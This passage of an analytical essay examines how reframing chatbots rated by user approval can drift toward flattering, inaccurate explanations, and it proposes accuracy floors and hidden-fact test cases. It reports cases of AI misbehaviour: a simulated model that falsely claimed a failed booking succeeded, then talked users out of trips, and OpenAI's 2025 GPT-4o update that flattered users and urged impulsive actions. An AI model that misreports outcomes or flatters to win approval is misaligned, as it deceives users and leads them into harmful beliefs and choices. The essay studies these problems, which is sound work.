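The countermeasures helped only partly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably.

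Therapy-talk is about harmful actions, whereas a reframe offers an explanation. A second setting is closer to reframing because the user can't check what the chatbot says. The user asks it to book a ticket, and the booking fails. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users liked hearing that. When the researchers filtered out such lies, it learned to talk people out of making the trip. Someone reading a reframe about their manager's motives also can't see the manager's reasons, and may approve of a pleasant account of them.

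The experiment was a simulation with small models, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected problems. It shows that training on approval can produce targeted harm, but not how likely this is with real users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI provided a real example the following year when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

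The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI normally combines several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. Its early assessment is that it believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Because the changes were made together, the effect of the clicks alone can't be determined from this incident.

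OpenAI's reviews before release did not stop the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to release the update based on the users' response. It later said this was the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

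A reframing tool that selects models by user ratings would repeat part of this process. The trial users' approval wasn't independent evidence that the update was good, because training had made the model better at winning approval. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

### How people rate advice that takes their side

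Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, directly tested whether people prefer advice that flatters them. They also broadened the definition of sycophancy to include what they call social sycophancy, which matters for reframing because a model can contradict a user's statement and still validate the user. For example, a user might write "I think I did something wrong" and the model might answer "You did what's right for you".

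A pleasing reframe usually disagrees with the user's negative claim, such as "I'm bad at my job". A test that only counts how often a model agrees with the user's stated claim would record this as independence. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a change to training that keeps a model from agreeing more with users' stances. For reframing, this has the same limitation, because it wouldn't prevent the model from rejecting a harsh thought in favour of a flattering one.

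In their first study, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of these cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the one closest to real use, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose model took their side felt more in the right than the other group, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. Yet they rated the answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

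In the other two experiments, participants imagined a conflict, read one reply and wrote to the other person. Of those whose reply disapproved of their actions, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose reply took their side. The reply's tone, warm or machine-like, made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, so changing a model's tone is unlikely to remove the effect.

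Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". This suggests that users can't be relied on to mark down flattering answers, because they often don't notice the flattery.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge an important gap in the experiments: both models took a definite view of the user, with no neutral version for comparison. Some of the preference may be a dislike of criticism, and people might have been just as happy with a tactful answer that left the question open. The conflicts were also ones in which the user might have been at fault, so the findings may not apply to people who blame themselves too much, for whom more confidence in their own conduct could be healthy.

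These results are compatible with the finding that users of the Mental Health America tool disliked overly positive reframes, since an answer can take the user's side without being cheerful.

### Do people generally reward flattery?

The evidence that ordinary preference data favour flattery is weaker. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined three large datasets in which people had compared answers from models. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common result, and the preference for agreeable answers was often strongest when the user was right.

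The raters' role may explain part of the variation. On mistaken claims about morality or relationships, raters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, and by 3.4 points in a dataset whose paid raters pretended to be the user. In the third dataset, which samples raters from five countries to capture diverse values, raters preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive. But someone who rates a reframe of their own thought has a personal stake, as Chatbot Arena's users and the participants in Cheng's live experiment did.

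Researchers also disagree about how much preference training adds to sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes the mixed findings partly to a flaw in a common test, which counts how often a model changes its answer after the user objects. A model may change its answer because the user influenced it or because it was never confident in the answer, and training affects the model's confidence much more than it affects the user's influence.

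The same paper describes a test by Cheng and colleagues that avoids both this flaw and the need to know who is right. The test presents a moral conflict from each side in turn. In 48% of cases, models affirmed whichever side the user took. The two sides can't both be right, so at least one answer in each such pair was unjustified. A developer could test a reframing model the same way, using an employee's and their manager's accounts of one incident.

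Sycophancy varies widely among current models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested 14 of them, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to 47.88%. The test used single messages from invented users, so these figures don't predict rates in real conversations, but they do show that developers can make models that rarely fail this kind of test.

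All 14 models agreed more when the prompt included a one-paragraph profile of the user. The average increase was 6.97 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. Giving a reframing tool a memory might therefore supply facts, such as the missed deadlines, that help the model avoid a false explanation, but the added information about the user could also make it more likely to take their side.

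## Whether the criteria would catch a pleasing but inaccurate reframe

The example from the first section can be used to test the rating criteria, because it includes facts that the model and the raters don't have. The invented user wrote "My manager moved me off the project I was leading" and "I'm bad at my job", but left out three missed deadlines and a warning. These were the two reframes:

Reframe A: "Being moved off one project doesn't show I'm bad at my job. I don't know why it happened, so I'll ask her what to change."

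Reframe B: "It hurts after all the work I put in. This was a staffing decision, not a judgement of me, so I'll put my energy into the next project."

B gives a false reason for the manager's decision, and A gives none. Good criteria should rank A higher, or at least not reward B for its explanation.

### Reframe B against each criterion

The reframes are invented and nobody has scored them in a study, so the table is inference from how researchers define each criterion.

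| Criterion | Likely effect on B's score, compared with A's | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | Lowers it slightly | B states a cause without evidence |
| Addressing thinking traps | Little or none | B drops the sweeping "bad at my job", and the measure doesn't count new traps |
| Positivity | Little or none | The wording is mixed, with hurt followed by a plan |
| Empathy | Raises it | B starts with the user's hurt, and A doesn't mention feelings |
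| Actionability | Lowers it slightly | Putting energy into the next project is vaguer than asking the manager what to change |
| Specificity | Raises it if a person does the rating | B names a particular cause |
| Readability | None | The formula gives 3.0 for A and 3.7 for B, so both are easy to read |
| Meaning preservation | None | B contradicts nothing the user wrote about the event |
| Factuality, rated by an expert | Lowers it if the expert counts the cause as an invented detail | The user's account doesn't mention staffing |
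| Relatability, rated by a practitioner | Little or none | The practitioner doesn't know about the deadlines |
| Relatability, rated by the user | Could go either way | The user may remember the warning or prefer not to think about it |

Apart from the user's own rating, B's explanation would lose points only on rationality and expert factuality. The reason is that nothing in the user's account supports it, so it would lose just as many points if it were true.

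It is hard to predict how many points that would be, because researchers' own examples of good reframes sometimes contain unsupported details. Sharma and colleagues open their 2023 study with someone who is submitting a research paper and expects it to be rejected. The suggested reframe says the paper has some chance "due to its novel methodology and potential impact", though neither is mentioned in the situation. That reframe is cautious ("some chance"), and the person can judge how novel the method is. B is less defensible because it presents a guess about someone else's reasons as a fact. Zhou and colleagues, who trained models to shift explanations away from the person, suggest replacing "This failure proves I'm worthless" with "This was a tough situation, not a reflection of my abilities". B has the same form, so a rater who has learned from such examples may see nothing wrong with it.

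B's phrase "not a judgement of me" is mind reading, since it is a claim about what the manager thought. B should lose points for this under thinking traps, but it doesn't, because the measure lists only the traps in the original thought that the reframe addresses. The user wrote "I'm bad at my job", which is closer to overgeneralizing. If the user had written "She thinks I'm useless", B shouldn't get credit for addressing mind reading, because it would still be mind reading itself.

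The computed measure of specificity and a human rater might disagree. The computed score depends on similarity to the user's text, and A repeats more of it ("moved off", "project", "bad at my job"). A person asked which reframe is more specific could well choose B, because it gives a definite explanation, a staffing decision, while A says "I don't know why it happened". A can therefore score lower for admitting ignorance, even though specificity doesn't measure whether a reframe is true.

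### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose a human rater scores both reframes from 1 to 5 on five of the attributes, first after reading only the user's two sentences and again after learning about the deadlines and the warning. The scores below are invented.

| Attribute | A | B, facts hidden | B, facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Empathy | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Actionability | 5 | 4 | 4 |
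| Specificity | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Addressing thinking traps | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean | 4.20 | 4.40 | 4.00 |
| Mean with empathy counted twice | 3.83 | 4.50 | 4.17 |

With the facts hidden, B wins by 4.4 to 4.2. The rater noticed that B's explanation was unsupported and took off a point, but had no reason to take off more. The failure comes from missing information, which changing the weights can't supply. If rationality counts twice, the two reframes tie at 4.33, and if it counts three times, A wins by 4.43 to 4.29. But the same weights would also put A ahead for a user whose manager really had moved them for staffing reasons. Giving rationality more weight favors cautious reframes in general, which may be a sensible policy, but it doesn't help the rater detect that B is false.

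Once the rater knows the facts, B's rationality score falls to 2 and A wins by 4.2 to 4.0. If empathy counts twice, B wins again, by 4.17 to 3.83, even though the rater knows that B's explanation is false. This second failure happens because averaging lets a high empathy score make up for a low rationality score.

It takes only a small change in the weights to cause this. Let w be the weight on empathy, with every other attribute counting once. With the facts known, A's weighted total is 19 + 2w and B's is 15 + 5w, so B wins when

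15 + 5w > 19 + 2w, which means w > 4/3.

If empathy counts twice, B wins even with a rationality score of 1, the lowest possible, because its mean is 4.0 and A's is 3.83.

A developer who averages scores has to choose the weights. Zhou and colleagues' formula allows a different weight for each of its four scores, but the default weights are equal. When users pick the reframe they like best, their choices imply weights that nobody set. Empathy made the largest difference to what people picked on the Mental Health America website, so a double weight for it is plausible.

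A scores low for empathy because of its wording, and it could be warmer without being less accurate. A warmer version might be "It hurts to lose a project I worked hard on. I don't know why she moved me, so I'll ask her what to change." If the rater gives this version 5 for empathy and keeps A's other scores, its mean is 4.8, well above B's, even with the facts hidden. A developer could therefore prevent some bad choices by including a reframe that is both kind and careful among the candidates.

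But a model can polish B just as easily. If B ended with "so I'll ask her which project needs me next", it might score 5 for actionability and average 4.6. If it also scored 5 for thinking traps, it would tie with the warmer A at 4.8. As training improves everything else about the reframes, the ranking depends increasingly on whether the rater can tell a true explanation from a false one.

### What can be said for the criteria

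The preferences of visitors to the Mental Health America website suggest that raters penalize unrealistic claims. This would do little to catch B, which is realistic because managers often move people for staffing reasons.

A is accurate for everyone who types these two sentences. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that seven in ten of them were moved for staffing reasons. A rater who finds B plausible is then right about most of them, so someone could defend B as a reasonable bet. But B is false for the other three, who include those who most need to find out what went wrong. A rater who judges only plausibility can't tell which users B is false for.

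Therapists often lack facts too, so it would be unfair to blame a model for not knowing about deadlines the user never mentioned. B's fault is that it claims to know why the manager acted. A therapist who made the same guess could ask about it the next week, or notice that the client changed the subject. This is a reason to judge whole conversations where possible, because a good question earlier might have brought out the warning.

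Comfort can be a proper aim too. Someone lying awake at two in the morning may need sleep more than they need to understand their manager. Sharma and colleagues designed their tool to help in the moment, citing research which suggests that single sessions of this kind can improve long-term mental health. For a few hours, B might do as much good as a true explanation. But the warmer version of A also offers comfort, without leaving the user with a false belief to act on in the morning. The case for comfort is stronger when someone has suffered a loss and nothing can be done about it, but even then a reframe can acknowledge the pain without inventing a reason for the loss.

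Finally, many interpretations are neither true nor false. In Zhan and colleagues' breakup example, Andy blames himself and Betty blames her former partner. Their friend Carol could remind Andy that a relationship needs effort from both partners, and suggest to Betty that the breakup is a chance to reflect and grow. A record of the relationship couldn't refute Carol's suggestion to Betty. Her reminder to Andy is true in general, but it hints that his partner shared the blame, which the example doesn't establish.

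A rater can allow for this by judging a reframe claim by claim. "It hurts" describes a feeling, which the user can confirm. "I'll put my energy into the next project" is an intention, and it's accurate if the user means it. "This was a staffing decision, not a judgement of me" is about why another person did something, so it can be wrong. The accuracy criterion needs to apply only to claims like the last one, which leaves room for different outlooks.

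### Whether the negative thought is distorted

Several of the criteria are based on the assumption that the original thought is inaccurate. If the user really is struggling at work, a reframe can score well for dropping a thought that was partly right.

The theory of depressive realism goes further and holds that depressed people judge some things more accurately than other people. If it were generally true, reframing tools would often replace accurate thoughts with less accurate ones. The theory goes back to a 1979 experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, and researchers usually test the theory by asking people how much control they have over an event. In *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, for instance, an app played a sound that users couldn't influence. People without signs of depression overestimated their control, while mildly depressed people correctly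 put theirs close to zero.

*Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* describes a possible explanation for this result that is simpler than better judgement in the depressed group. Depressed participants respond less often, so their actions coincide with the event by chance less often, and they have fewer coincidences to mistake for control. Someone who always gives a low estimate of their control will also be right when they have none and wrong when they have some. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) found something like this in psychiatric patients with major depression, who underestimated their control when they had some.

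Attempts to repeat the original finding have had little success. *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) tested it in two samples. According to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*, people with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control in one sample, and symptoms predicted no particular bias in the other. HealthDay adds that depression made no difference to overconfidence when participants estimated their own intelligence test scores. There is some dispute about whether the study was close enough to the 1979 experiment to count as a direct replication.

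A much larger meta-analysis, *Depression and accuracy of judgment*, combined 151 samples with 33,043 people and found that depressed people were slightly less accurate (an effect size of 0.09). If accuracy follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen depressed person would be less accurate than a randomly chosen person without depression about 52.5% of the time. The meta-analysis in the first section found a similarly small difference in the opposite direction.

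The kind of judgement seems to matter more than the overall average. In the larger meta-analysis, realism was more likely when people judged themselves or their own control, and when the task was complex. Distortion was more likely in severe depression and when people had to interpret ambiguous social information. "I'm bad at my job", after a manager's unexplained decision, is both a judgement about oneself and an interpretation of ambiguous social information, so these findings don't settle whether the thought is more likely to be realistic or distorted.

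A person's mood is a poor guide to whether a particular thought is accurate. A tool shouldn't assume that a gloomy user sees clearly, or that a gloomy thought contains an error. Many users may not be depressed at all. The criteria would be safer if raters could judge a thought mostly accurate and then reward a reframe for helping the person respond to it.

### Feeling better about a problem that can be solved

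The user can probably do something about the missed deadlines, and that may change whether a comforting reframe helps. Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013), in *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation*, measured how well 170 participants could use reappraisal to change their emotions in the laboratory. They also measured participants' depression, how severe their recent life stress had been, and how much they could control it. People who were better at reappraisal were less depressed if their stress was uncontrollable, but more depressed if it was controllable.

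The proposed explanation is that bad feelings can push people to fix a problem, so someone who relieves them through reappraisal may leave the problem alone. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Keeping Emotions in Check May Not Always Benefit Psychological Health*, Allison Troy suggests that problem-solving and seeking support could work better when people can control a situation. Reframe A fits that suggestion because it encourages the user to ask the manager a question. Reframe B gives the user no reason to mention the deadlines to anyone.

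*Reappraisal Reconsidered* (Ford and Troy, 2019) reviews other evidence that feeling better can have drawbacks. In an economic game, people who used reappraisal to reduce feelings such as moral outrage accepted more unfair offers. In a game about risk, people who used it to reduce fear made riskier choices. People who play down a partner's aggression may also be more likely to stay in an abusive relationship. In each case, the unpleasant feeling carried useful information about how to act.

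The correlation with depression is weaker evidence, because Troy and colleagues didn't assign people to use reappraisal or to have a particular kind of stress. Haines, Gleeson and colleagues also point out in *The Wisdom to Know the Difference* that being good at reappraisal in a laboratory doesn't show how often someone uses it in daily life. So about ten times a day for a week, they asked 74 people how much they had used reappraisal and how much control they had felt. People who used reappraisal more in situations they couldn't control had higher well-being. How much people used it overall was unrelated to their well-being.

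Willroth, Young and colleagues (2025) repeated the daily-life study by Haines and colleagues with 285 US adults in *Preregistered Direct Replication and Extension of "The Wisdom to Know the Difference"*, having published their plan in advance. Their team included Ford, Troy and Mauss, who had helped develop the idea. They failed to reproduce the original result and found no evidence that matching reappraisal to the situation improves well-being. The correlation from the 2013 study hasn't itself failed a replication, but it has lost its main support from everyday life.

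These studies also don't separate accurate reappraisals from inaccurate ones, so they don't show that reframing a solvable problem is harmful in general. Someone can reappraise a solvable problem accurately, for example by deciding that three missed deadlines are a planning problem and not proof of incompetence. The narrower case against B is that anyone who believes the move was only about staffing will see no reason to change how they handle deadlines.

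### Giving the rater facts that the model doesn't have

The most direct remedy for missing information is to write test cases with hidden facts, where the model sees only what a user might type and the rater also sees what happened. The reframing studies in earlier sections didn't test models this way, but researchers have done something similar for general conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta labelled which claims deserved agreement, and Williams and colleagues knew that the ticket booking had failed when their chatbot claimed success.

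For reframing, the cases would work best in pairs. One version of the manager case would hide the missed deadlines, and the other would hide a reorganization of the whole team. The model would get the same text in both versions, so its answer couldn't depend on the hidden fact. Reframe A would be accurate in both versions, but B would be accurate in only one.

Whether B passes depends on how the developer combines the results. If eight of the ten hidden versions involve staffing, B is accurate in 80% of them, which may look like a good score. If a reframe has to be accurate in every version, B fails. The second rule suits claims that have no basis in what the model was given, but it would be too strict for ordinary inferences, such as assuming that someone who led a project put some work into it.

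This test has two weaknesses. First, a model can pass by never saying anything definite, so raters must also judge whether the reframe would help. Second, the hidden facts could be one-sided. If every case conceals a mistake by the user, a model trained on the test will learn to assume that users are at fault, which is no more accurate than flattering them. Some cases therefore need a hidden fact that makes the kinder explanation true.

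### A minimum score for accuracy

Adding an accuracy score to the average wouldn't be enough, because a false reframe that scores 5 on four criteria and 1 on accuracy averages 4.2, the same as an accurate one that scores 4 on those four and 5 on accuracy.

A minimum accuracy score keeps high scores on other criteria from making up for inaccuracy. The developer first rejects every reframe that scores below, say, 3 for accuracy, then compares the rest on empathy and the other criteria. In preference training, the same rule would stop a false reframe from becoming the preferred text in a pair. The cutoffs for *CRISP* didn't work this way, because they applied to averages.

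In the worked example, requiring a rationality score of at least 3 rules out B when the rater knows the facts, however heavily empathy is weighted. When the facts are hidden, B scores 4 and passes. The minimum therefore stops a high empathy score from offsetting a low rationality score, but it doesn't make up for missing information, so the rater also needs the hidden facts or some other source of evidence.

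Disagreement among raters is also a problem, because a single point can decide whether a reframe is kept. Even the psychologists in Zhan and colleagues' study often disagreed, so a developer would probably need several ratings of any reframe close to the cutoff.

### Reframes that admit what is unknown

Outside a test, nobody can give the model the hidden facts, but it can avoid claiming to know them, as A does with the manager's reasons. Its instructions could include leaving a cause open unless the user has given one.

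A reframing tool could also put the supporting words from the user's account beside each factual claim. B's staffing decision would have nothing beside it, and the user might then ask whether it was true. This would adapt a design goal of Xu and colleagues, who wanted their chatbot to connect every interpretation to the user's own words so that people could inspect it and decide whether it fit. They also wanted uncertainty and disagreement to remain acceptable responses.

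It is unclear whether this would work. Few users pressed the buttons for correcting the progress cards, and pressing "Agree" only confirms that an interpretation feels right to the user. People may also like uncertain reframes less, which the experiments by Cheng and colleagues didn't test. On its own, "I don't know why it happened" could also keep an anxious person awake. A is better because it includes a next step.

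### Predictions and later follow-up

If a reframe contains a prediction, the user can find out whether it was right. For example, B could become "If this was a staffing decision, she'll be able to tell me what changed on the team," and the user could then ask her. "Things will work out" can't be tested this way, because almost anything that happens is compatible with it.

Testing predictions is ordinary practice in CBT. Padesky, for example, suggests filming a client who thinks they looked weird. The reframing studies described in earlier sections didn't record whether the predictions in a model's reframes came true. A tool that did could build up evidence about accuracy that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the text. Some predictions would still be hard to settle, since a tactful manager might mention staffing and keep her opinion of the user's work to herself. Others would be dangerous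 to test, and a tool shouldn't encourage someone to confront a violent partner to see if a reframe is correct.

The simplest way to collect such results is to follow up. A few weeks later, the tool could ask what the person has since learned about the situation and whether they still believe the reframe. Sharma and colleagues call evaluating long-term outcomes critical and leave it to future research. Held and colleagues followed users of their Socratic tool for four weeks, but they measured symptoms, which can improve whether or not a new belief is true.

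Follow-up would also have gaps, and the tool would need consent and a way to contact people. Most participants in Sharma and colleagues' second study left before the end of a single session, and a survey a month later would probably lose many more. Among those who did reply, a user who believes B would have had no reason to ask the manager anything, and could truthfully say that nothing has contradicted it. A follow-up question is more likely to expose the mistake if the reframe, like A, prompted the user to find out.
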